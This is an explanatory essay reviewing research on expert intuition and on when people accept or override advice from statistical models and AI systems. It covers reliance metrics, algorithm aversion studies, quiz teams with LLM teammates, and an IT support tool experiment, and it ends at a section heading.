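# Experience, intuition and AI advice: when skilled people accept or override a model

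## Experience, intuition and the choice to accept or override a model

Many people who do skilled work now get advice from a model before they decide. A model here means any system that turns data into a prediction, a score, a recommendation or a finished piece of work, and it can be as simple as a formula with a few weights. People can accept the model's output as their own decision or override it by deciding against it. Radiologists, hiring managers, weather forecasters and programmers all make this choice, using judgement they have built up over years. Psychologists have studied that kind of judgement since the 1940s, but most research measuring how well people choose between their own judgement and an AI system's output dates from the past few years.

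In the early 1990s, researchers studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Suppose the hospital adds a model that estimates the risk of infection from laboratory results. It gives one infant a low estimate, but an experienced nurse is sure that something is wrong and cannot say why. If the nurse is right, accepting the estimate delays treatment, and if the model is right, overriding it gives a healthy newborn unnecessary drugs. Does this kind of experience help people recognize when a model is wrong, or does it mostly make them more confident?

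### How practice becomes intuition

Researchers on expertise use "intuition" to mean a judgement that comes quickly from recognising a familiar pattern, without steps that the person can state. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called it "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." The idea comes from work on chess. Strong players see a few good moves almost at once, and they do not search through more moves than weak players do. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the experiment that showed why. Chess masters who glanced at a position from a real game could recall it much better than novices could, but they lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so their memory was no better in general. They had stored patterns from play, between 50,000 and 100,000 by one estimate, and a familiar pattern brought a good move to mind.

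A person learning to drive recites instructions (check the blind spot, then change lanes) and drives worse when distracted. After a few thousand hours, the driver does these steps automatically. Larrick and Feiler point out that this change also makes the skill hard to describe, so experts' accounts of their own methods are often incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge.

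Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. In structured interviews about particular incidents, researchers drew out a range of cues that the neonatal nurses had used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers built a training programme on the results. So the nurses had been responding to something real in the infants. A model that learned only from written records would have been unlikely to find cues that nobody had written down.

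Klein's own account of intuition, the recognition-primed decision model, came from studying commanders of firefighting crews. He and two colleagues wanted to know how commanders chose well with no time to compare options. They found that commanders usually considered only one option, though they had expected them to compare two.

The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind of situation, and this brings a plausible action to mind, such as sending a crew in through the front of the house. The commander then imagines carrying it out, considering where the flames will have spread by the time the crew reaches the stairs and whether the floor will hold. If the commander foresees no problem, the order is given. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the plan and imagines it again. The commander drops the plan only when no easy adjustment works, then tests the next most plausible action in the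 same way. The search stops at the first action that works, which may not be the best one available.

Experts recognize a pattern that suggests an option, then check that option with slower, deliberate thought. A model's output fits this sequence poorly because the expert's own recognition did not produce it. The expert can test the output by imagining the consequences, but may not know what prompted it.

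Timing may matter too. In a 2004 study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of every feature visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. The list was accurate, but only some of the features were relevant. Trainees did better when they read the list first, while family doctors and dermatologists did worse, apparently because it interrupted a routine that already led them to the relevant features. The study did not involve a model, so it is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that the same help will suit both beginners and experienced practitioners.

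### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent his career studying people whose intuitions worked, while Kahneman had spent his on experiments in which intuitions failed. Kahneman's own intuition had also failed early on, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain. Kahneman and Klein expected their joint paper to record their disagreements, but they ended up agreeing on two conditions that have to hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition.

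One condition is that the environment contains regular cues, meaning stable links between things a person could notice and what happens next. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives some sign of it. Traders have no comparable sign of where a share price is going, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it. Regular cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker has regular cues, for example, and skilled players still lose hands.

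The other condition is that the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and through feedback on whether their judgements were right. Kahneman and Klein want that feedback to be fast and unambiguous. Bad feedback can be worse than none, and they give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the people he had picked out, which made his record look excellent.

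These conditions are more useful for classifying tasks than professions. An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein draw on found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on hints of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. People who have earned their confidence on one task tend to carry it over to the next, where it may not be justified.

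Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. An intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a misleading shortcut. According to Kahneman and Klein, how sure people feel depends largely on how well their information hangs together, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very certain. Larrick and Feiler write that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Yet people deciding whether to accept a model's output often have only their confidence to go on. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found signs that people's initial confidence affects whether they follow AI advice that conflicts with their own answer. Rejecting the advice helps only when it is wrong, so confident people do not necessarily make better choices.

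The two conditions help to settle whether an intuition carries information, but not whether the model lacks that information. Where cues are regular and feedback is plentiful, a model can usually learn too, and it will apply what it has learned more consistently than a person does, an advantage found repeatedly in laboratory comparisons of experts with formulas. The nurse's case for overriding the model is strongest if the infant shows something that is absent from the laboratory results. Private information means facts like this about the case, which the person knows and the model never received.

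### Task complexity, and what years do not measure

How much experience can add also depends on how complex the task is. Robert Wood's 1986 paper *Task Complexity* gives the standard definition, which divides complexity into three types. Component complexity is the number of separate acts a task requires and separate cues a person has to take in. Coordinative complexity is how far those acts and cues depend on one another, including their order and timing. Dynamic complexity is how much the links between actions and results change during the work. A long tax form has high component complexity. It gains coordinative complexity if one answer determines how to fill in ten other boxes, and dynamic complexity if the rules change halfway through the year.

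Complexity can work for or against experienced people. They can use patterns they have learned to handle a task with many interlocking cues, which would confuse a beginner. But complexity also makes feedback harder to interpret, because a bad result could have many causes, and old patterns become outdated when a task changes quickly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people without expertise tend to rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex. It also reports that researchers often leave task difficulty out of their measurements.

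Domain experience is time spent doing a particular kind of work, while skill is how well someone does it. Researchers usually measure experience in years or number of cases. Larrick and Feiler tie expertise to superior performance that a person can reproduce, since a few good results may be luck. Experience is normally necessary for skill but does not guarantee it. People stop improving if their practice no longer challenges them, and a doctor who sees thousands of elementary cases becomes very good at those but not necessarily at harder ones. In tasks with poor feedback, experience may not improve performance at all. Early studies, for example, found practising clinical psychologists no better at psychological diagnosis than psychology students.

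Seniority is a position that an organisation grants, sometimes for skill and sometimes for reputation or length of service. An astrologer can be senior, fluent and entirely consistent without ever predicting anything correctly. A study that groups participants by years in the job measures experience rather than skill. If the veterans in such a study do no better with a model than the newcomers, skill might still have made a difference that the grouping did not reveal.

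### Four outcomes and two measures

Once a model has produced an output, accepting or overriding it leads to one of four outcomes.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Right decision | Over-reliance: an error the person let through |
| **The person overrides** | Under-reliance: an error the person added | In a yes-or-no case, right decision |

With more than two possible answers, someone can override a wrong output and still choose another wrong answer.

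People can err by accepting a model's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over evidence against it, pushes them towards the first error. Kahneman and Klein connect this bias with a loss of vigilance, as people who supervise an algorithm become more passive. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, pushes people towards the second error. A single error doesn't prove either tendency, because someone who accepts a wrong output, for example, may have had no evidence against it.

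*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people had difficulty telling good AI output from bad. The test used 122 hard questions, most of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

For a finer measurement, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, then see the model's answer, then answer again. They compute two ratios:

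Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person was wrong at first, the model was right and the person switched to its answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person was right at first, the model was wrong and the person kept their answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong)

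Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect chooser would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 online participants who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, helped by a model that was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. Without explanations of the model's output, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance only 30%. People mostly kept their first answer, right or wrong. Adding explanations, given as highlighted words, raised relative AI reliance to 39% and left self-reliance about the same.

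In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 laypeople to sort imaginary patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of two models. Each model was wrong in half of the cases shown, but one had been trained on data with a high proportion of dengue cases and heavily favoured that diagnosis. Relative self-reliance averaged 0.75 with the biased model and 0.58 with the balanced one, while relative AI reliance was 0.12 with the biased model and 0.55 with the balanced one. Most participants had stopped using the biased model's advice, including the half that was right, so their higher self-reliance does not by itself show that they were better at resisting bad advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret the drop in AI reliance as a form of aversion that sets in when people notice a pattern of errors.

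The ratios still have several limits. They leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the model's, including those where both were wrong, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. They also need a first answer given without the model, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real jobs never produce one because the model's output is on the screen from the start. Asking for a first answer may also change the result, since people can anchor on what they have already said. The ratios weigh all errors equally, so a missed infection counts no more than a needless test. They also require a known right answer, which is often missing when the model's output is a report or a plan.

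A more basic gap is that researchers have developed fairly careful methods but have hardly used them to study experienced professionals doing their own jobs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers.

### One hundred cases

A hypothetical example shows what experience would have to contribute. Suppose that, in 100 yes-or-no cases, a model alone gets 85 right, an expert alone gets 80 right, and both are right on 72. Then only the model is right on 13 cases, only the expert is right on 8, and neither is right on 7. The two therefore disagree on 21 cases, and the expert is right on 8 of those.

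| What the expert does in the 21 disagreements | Model errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model every time | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Overrides the model every time | 8 | 13 | 80 |
| Overrides 10, picked at random | about 4 | about 6 | about 83 |
| Overrides 10, including 7 of the expert's 8 | 7 | 3 | 89 |

In a yes-or-no case, each override either gains or loses one right answer, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. This expert is right 80% of the time overall but in only 38% of the disagreements. Most of the expert's 80 correct answers are in cases that the model also gets right, so being usually right is a bad reason for this expert to override the model.

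The example also shows why the two ratios don't measure accuracy. The expert in the last row accepts the model's answer in 10 of the 13 cases that only the model gets right, for a relative AI reliance of 0.77, and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 8 that only the expert gets right, for a relative self-reliance of 0.88. The total number of correct answers is 72 + (13 × 0.77) + (8 × 0.88), or 89. The 13 and the 8 depend on how the model's mistakes overlap with the expert's, which neither ratio measures, so the same two ratios would give a different total if the overlap were different.

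Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a model does better than chance on yes-or-no cases and a person cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, overriding some of them will on average never beat accepting them all. They also show that overriding too many outputs makes any gain impossible. A model that is right 85 times in 100 leaves only 15 errors to fix, so anyone who overrides more than 30 of its outputs will end up with fewer than 85 right, even if they correct all 15 errors.

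Getting people to accept or override a model more often is therefore not an improvement in itself, and it is fairly easy to do by accident. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with a model that used both photographs and specifications. Some participants could see the model's separate assessment of each source. When the two assessments matched, these participants followed the model more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

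In the table, the expert who overrides at random and the expert who overrides selectively know the same things about the cases when working alone, and each overrides the model ten times. The selective expert finishes with about six more right answers. When the model is more accurate overall, the value of experience lies in choosing which cases to override.

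## Laboratory experiments on expertise, task difficulty and advice from a formula

In the hundred-case example, the model was right slightly more often than the expert, and real comparisons usually give the same result. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies in which statistical formulas and human judges predicted the same things, such as academic results, parole violations and psychiatric patients' response to electroshock therapy. The formula won or tied in all but one study, and counting that one as a human win was generous, according to *Don’t Touch the Computer*, a Behavioral Scientist essay on people who work with algorithms. In 2000 Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the formulas in those studies were 10% more accurate on average. They also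 beat the human judges far more often than they lost.

Much of a formula's advantage comes from how it combines information. Someone reading applications may let a good essay outweigh poor grades in the morning but not after lunch, while a formula gives each item the same weight every time. *Education increases decision-rule use* reports that predictions of performance are more accurate when a rule combines the information than when a person does it in their head, though people at work often still do it in their heads. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout write that formulas generally do at least as well as experts, provided that both have the same evidence.

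### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a person and a formula don't always have the same evidence. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and then you hear that he is in hospital with his leg in a cast. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so you would be right to ignore its prediction. The broken leg is an extreme example of private information, because it almost settles the outcome by itself and is so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include it.

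But nearly every case has some feature that the formula leaves out, such as an applicant's nervousness or a patient's recent house move. Somebody has to decide whether that feature matters, using the same kind of judgement that did worse than the formula in most of Meehl's studies. Suppose a formula gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A person thinks they have spotted a broken leg in ten of the cases, but only one is real. Overriding the formula in that case corrects one error. In the other nine cases the formula is right about eight times, so overriding it loses eight right answers and gains one, and the total falls from 90 to about 84.

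People seem to overrule models too often. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of freestyle chess, in which players may consult computer programs during the game. A pair of American amateurs won the first tournament, in 2005. Some grandmasters have failed badly because they overruled the computer too much. The best freestyle players overrule it only a handful of times in a game.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, give several possible reasons why people don't follow a formula's advice. One is that a formula's advantage is statistical. A doctor may accept that a formula is right for 87% of patients and doctors alone for 74%, but still be unable to tell whether a particular patient is one the formula would get right and doctors would get wrong. Another, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested, is selective memory.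 People like to retell stories of unorthodox decisions that worked, and don't retell the ones that failed.

Professionals have often not used the formula at all. Sieck and Arkes describe an equation for detecting acute heart disease in emergency patients, which was very accurate in a trial where doctors had to use it. When its use became optional in the same emergency room, doctors applied it to 2.8% of patients. Of 91 auditors rating bonds, only two consistently used an equation that would have helped them. These professionals mostly never looked at the output, perhaps because it was extra work, so we can't tell from these figures how well they would have chosen once they had seen it.

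### Knowing more and doing worse

In the classic experiment on this question, reported in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) first quizzed people on the rules of baseball. They then showed participants three players from each of 19 seasons and asked which one had won that year's Most Valuable Player award. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and his team's position in the standings. They also learned that a simple rule, always choosing the player whose team had finished highest, would be right about 75% of the time.

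People who had done badly on the quiz used the rule more and picked significantly more winners than people who had done well. The more knowledgeable group was more confident. Fans may have seen a player with an outstanding batting average on a second-placed team as an exception to the rule, while people who barely follow baseball would not have been tempted to override it.

The quiz measured knowledge of baseball, not years of experience or skill at picking award winners. The fans may also have differed from the others in ways besides confidence (perhaps they enjoyed guessing more). Sieck and Arkes call the evidence for overconfidence here indirect. Later experiments, reported in *The illusion of knowledge*, came closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. People predicted the results of professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score, and half of them also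 learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident. It also made predictions less accurate, partly because people bet on familiar teams against the odds.

Sieck and Arkes then tried to change people's confidence directly. Their participants had to judge from five facts whether a potential juror supported physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely consulted it, performed worse than it did, and greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Telling them the right answer after each case did not correct their overconfidence. They became less overconfident only in the third experiment, when they got fuller feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. They then used the equation more and made better judgements. This is good evidence that overconfidence causes at least some of the neglect of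 the equation, though participants in at least the first experiment were introductory psychology students rather than experts.

The failure of ordinary feedback is surprising because fast, clear feedback is one of the conditions for trustworthy intuition. Arkes and colleagues had already found something similar in another experiment, which Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adapting to the algorithm*. People looked at three grades on a student's report card and judged whether the student had made the honours roll. A rule based on counting the A's was right 70% of the time. Some participants were warned that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do much worse. Most still departed from the rule and did worse than if they had followed it, and they departed from it more when they got feedback.

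A likely reason is that the cues only loosely predict the answer. Someone who always follows a rule that is right 70% of the time will still be wrong in three cases out of ten, and each mistake looks like a reason to try something else. Immediate feedback on single cases can therefore draw people away from the best strategy available.

### Seeing the model make a mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues studied how a model's mistakes affect people's trust in it. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They had to predict how real MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

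The researchers randomly put people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

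People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Four more studies, including one with 1,036 people online, gave the same result. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of driving, where most people who choose a bad route dismiss the mistake, but many would stop trusting a GPS that made it.

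The term "algorithm aversion" comes from this paper, in which participants became averse to the model after seeing it make errors. Participants who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, the paper doesn't show that humans dislike algorithms in general, though people often cite it as proof that they do.

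There are two further reasons to be careful about applying the result to experienced professionals. The laboratory participants were in their early twenties on average and were only pretending to be admissions officers. They also had to take all ten of the model's forecasts or none, whereas most professionals can accept some forecasts and override others, and experience might help them choose which. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Still, the original result suggests how experience could backfire. Someone who has worked with a model for years has seen many more of its mistakes than a newcomer has, and may remember those better than the cases it got right.

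### Measuring how far people move

Logg and colleagues wanted a finer measure than a choice between all and nothing, so they used the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Suppose you guess that a man weighs 143 pounds, get advice that he weighs 163, and change your guess to 152. You have moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, so your weight of advice is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45.

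In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants guessed the weight of a man in a photograph. All of them got the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm relied on it more than those who thought it came from other people, who gave it an average weight of only 0.30. The same preference appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs and even whether two strangers would find each other attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from other people.

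People give too little weight to almost any advice. If you get one estimate from a randomly chosen person, you should usually average it with your own, which means moving 50% of the way towards it, but people typically move only 30% to 35%. Someone who rejects a model's advice may therefore trust their own judgment too much rather than distrust models. In one experiment, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

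In the last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 experts who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the man's weight and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then got advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people.

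The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 30% typical in studies of advice, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice seemed to come from people, but the public made better forecasts than the professionals with the algorithm's advice.

This is probably the most widely cited evidence that experts resist algorithms, but it's weaker than it sounds. The accuracy result depends on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, but they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice on that question may well have been right to. The professionals also differed from the public in many ways besides experience. For example, all but three were men, and they were seven years older on average.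 Most importantly, they discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms. This general reluctance to take advice fits with an earlier study, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

### When the task gets harder

People could reasonably rely more on a model when they are less able to do the task themselves. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, tested this by giving people identical advice and telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a crowd, so that the results would not just reflect overconfidence. On a task with a correct answer, people relied more on the algorithm as the task became harder.

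Relying more on a model for hard tasks is useful only if the model is better than the person at those tasks. Liang and colleagues designed an experiment with this condition, in which students watched a field of moving dots and judged whether some were drifting left or right. On easy displays, nearly all the relevant dots were easy to see and students were right about 95% of the time, but on hard ones they were close to guessing. The students knew that an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both. They could ask for its recommendation whenever they liked, but had to wait one second for it.

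Most of the 162 students who took part in this version hardly ever asked for help on easy displays, with a median of 7 requests in 240 trials. On hard displays they asked between 30% and 40% of the time, depending on their training. They were right to ask more often on hard displays, but their scores show that they still didn't ask often enough.

| How students could use the algorithm | Easy displays right | Hard displays right | Average |
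|---|---|---|---|
| Never | about 95% | about 53% | about 74% |
| Always | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only on hard displays | about 95% | 70% | about 83% |
| What they actually did | 95% | 61% | 78% |

The students achieved roughly half of the possible gain. In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues told some students that they should use the algorithm for the hard displays. This group still asked for it only 56% of the time, not reliably more than the 47% among students without the hint. Some students may have wanted to get better at the task themselves.

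On easy displays, the students usually rejected a recommendation when it was wrong. On hard displays, they agreed with it at least 83% of the time whether it was right or wrong, because they had no independent way to check it. They were good at judging which kind of display they needed help with, but the experiment made that unusually simple. In many real jobs, the cases that are hard for a person are hard for the model too.

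It is not clear whether experts respond to difficulty in the same way. Liang's participants were psychology undergraduates, and the review by Raees and Papangelis found the link between complexity and reliance among people without expertise. People can rely more on a model in hard cases only if they notice which cases are hard for them, and experience could make them better or worse at noticing. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1987 study of bridge players in which the experts were extremely good at estimating their chances of making a contract, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players learn the result of every hand, but the national-security professionals were answering questions whose outcomes would not be known for months. The professionals stuck closely to their own estimates even though the questions were hard for everyone. Logg and colleagues did not compare easy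 questions with hard ones, however, so we can't tell whether the professionals would have changed their estimates even less on easy ones.

### Skilled quiz players with AI teammates

Competitive quiz players also find out quickly when they are wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments for 23 players with one to more than seven years of competitive experience. They played in nine teams, and before each round every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. These agents were built on language models (the technology behind chatbots), including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%, and the players had to work out for themselves which ones were accurate.

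In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI teammate's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. Following an AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59% of the time, and always picking the better one with hindsight would have been right 78% of the time.

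Gor and colleagues count under-reliance when the team was wrong at first, the right answer appeared somewhere in the AI output, and the team kept its answer. This happened in 3.9% of such cases. They count over-reliance when the team was right at first, at least one AI answer was wrong, and the team switched. This happened in 1.7%. Like the baseball fans, the skilled players erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, but the gap is small, a few dozen answers in all.

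Both rates also look better than they otherwise would because they include cases in which the players had no answer, and so nothing to override the AI with, or weren't confident in the one they had. These made up about half of all cases, and the players took an AI answer in 96% of them. But when the players had a wrong answer that one AI teammate shared and the other AI had the right answer, they kept their wrong answer 64.5% of the time. They also made the opposite error more often when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, giving up a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

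People can rarely check a formula's number before the outcome is known, but a quiz player who couldn't think of an answer may recognise the right one on seeing it, or notice that a wrong one doesn't fit one of the clues. Gor and colleagues went through recordings of the tournaments to find out why teams chose as they did. When the AIs disagreed and the team changed its answer, the players relied on their own knowledge about three-quarters of the time, and they were right in 91% of those cases. They rarely went by the AIs' confidence scores, and when they did they were right only 55% of the time. The analysis covers only cases where somebody had offered a right answer. Expertise could help here in a way it couldn't in the MBA experiment, because the players could judge the answer itself as well as its source.

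Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI's answers. Teams of middling skill struck the best balance between relying on the AI too little and too much. One strong team tended to under-rely on it, and one weak team tended to over-rely on it. With only nine teams, these results are only suggestive.

The other part of the game was closer to the choice Dietvorst and colleagues had offered. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question with an answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer that question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. In the MBA experiment, abandoning the model after seeing it err was a mistake, because the model was still better than the people. In this game, though,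 the AIs were wrong in 29% of their interruptions and the humans in 20%, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and missed points its AI teammates would have won.

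## IT support staff and an automated repair tool

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, tested people on tasks from their own jobs, unlike the quiz players, and recorded how long each had worked in the field. The participants worked in the IT department of an Indian technology company with more than 100,000 employees. The department's support staff, about 500 people, look after the company's computer systems and spend roughly a quarter of the day on help tickets, the forms that other employees submit when they need a password reset, access to part of the network or a security problem fixed.

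The company has more than 7,000 runbooks, each with step-by-step instructions for fixing a recurring problem. With the right runbook, staff can resolve about 90% of tickets. But the description in a ticket often doesn't make clear which runbook applies, and staff told the researchers that finding the right one can easily take 30 minutes. They then have to carry out the steps, such as logging into a server, finding a user in a directory and granting a permission.

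### How the tool worked

The company's engineers built a tool, which Allen and Choudhury call AutomateIT, to search for the right runbook and fix the problem. They trained it on the text of more than a million tickets, each labelled with its correct runbook. The tool gives extra weight to words that are frequent in one ticket but rare in the rest, so the name of an unusual program counts for more than "server" or "please". It uses these weighted words and short sequences of words to calculate how similar a new ticket is to each of the 7,000 runbooks, then lists every runbook that scores above a threshold, such as 60%.

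The user picks a runbook from the list and checks the settings the tool has filled in, such as a server address. Tickets often contain too little information for the tool to get these right, so the user may have to correct them. The software then carries out the whole runbook automatically. It shows the user a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", but not the steps behind it. A user who thinks none of the options is right can return the ticket for someone to fix manually later.

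### The experiment

The company ran the experiment, with some design advice from Allen and Choudhury. Managers strongly encouraged staff to take part, and 154 volunteered, though one called in sick. The volunteers got an hour of training on the tool, but nobody told them how accurate it was. Its top recommendation was right for about 90% of the tickets, and the organisers had checked that the right runbook was always among its recommendations.

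Participants had four hours in a supervised room to deal with eight tickets. They did four by hand and the same four with the tool, with details such as user names changed, and the order of the two versions was random. The design compares each participant's work with and without the tool, so differences in general competence between participants can't be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

Overall, participants resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be chance. But the results varied a lot with experience. The table gives the estimated change in the share of tickets resolved when people used the tool.

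| Years of IT experience | Approximate number of people | Change with the tool, all tickets | Change with the tool, first appearances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 45 | −21 points | −29 points |
| 4–6 | 44 | +16 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| 7–9 | 26 | +20 points | +21 points |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5 points (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |

On a graph, the benefit of the tool rises with experience and then falls, a shape called an inverted U. Allen and Choudhury also fitted a curve to the data, in which the part of the benefit that depends on experience is:

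(0.085 × years) − (0.006 × years²)

The squared term is small at first but grows faster than the linear term. The curve peaks at 0.085 ÷ (2 × 0.006), or about seven years.

People saw most tickets twice, and might have done better the second time just because they had seen the problem before. Allen and Choudhury therefore repeated the analysis using only the first time each person saw a ticket, and the last column of the table gives the results. They regard these as confirmation. The least experienced staff still lost and those with seven to nine years of experience still gained, but the gain among people with four to six years disappeared. The remaining gain is based on only 123 tickets.

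### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury had predicted an inverted U, arguing that experience has two opposing effects on how well people work with a model. It makes them better at judging whether the model's advice is right, but also more averse to taking advice that is right. The ability to judge advice grows quickly in the first years and then levels off, as in most learning on the job, while aversion starts low and keeps growing.

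Suppose a worker's first three years of experience improve their results with the tool by 12 points through better judgement, the next three by 6 and the three after that by 2, while aversion lowers them by a further 4 points in each period. The worker gains 8 points in the first period and 2 in the second, then loses 2 in the third. The fall requires aversion to keep growing after ability has nearly stopped, because if ability alone levelled off, the worker's results would stay the same.

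The evidence for growing aversion came mainly from laboratory studies, including Arkes and colleagues' baseball experiment and Logg and colleagues' comparison of national-security professionals with the public. Those professionals also discounted advice from people, so the "aversion" in this theory may be partly a reluctance to take anyone's advice.

The theory predicts which workers will benefit most, but not whether any will do worse with a tool than without it. Allen and Choudhury had not expected the least experienced staff to do so much worse, so they looked for reasons in the tool's log files and in interviews with participants.

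In the logs, the tool's top recommendation was right on about 90 of every 100 tickets handled with it. People rejected 14 of these right recommendations. Of the 10 wrong ones, they accepted 6 and replaced 4 with the right runbook. So they overrode the tool about 18 times and were right to do so only about 4 times. They ended up with the right runbook for 80 tickets, but would have had it for 90 if they had always accepted the top recommendation. About nine of the 80 tickets with the right runbook still went unresolved, which could happen if the user didn't correct the settings.

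When staff rejected a correct recommendation, they handed the ticket back in 79% of cases rather than choosing a different runbook. This was common among both the least and the most experienced staff. The experiment counted these tickets as unresolved, but in ordinary work someone would then fix them by hand. The 21-point loss among the least experienced staff therefore probably overstates the harm the tool would do in practice, where the result would often be wasted time.

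### Why people handed tickets back

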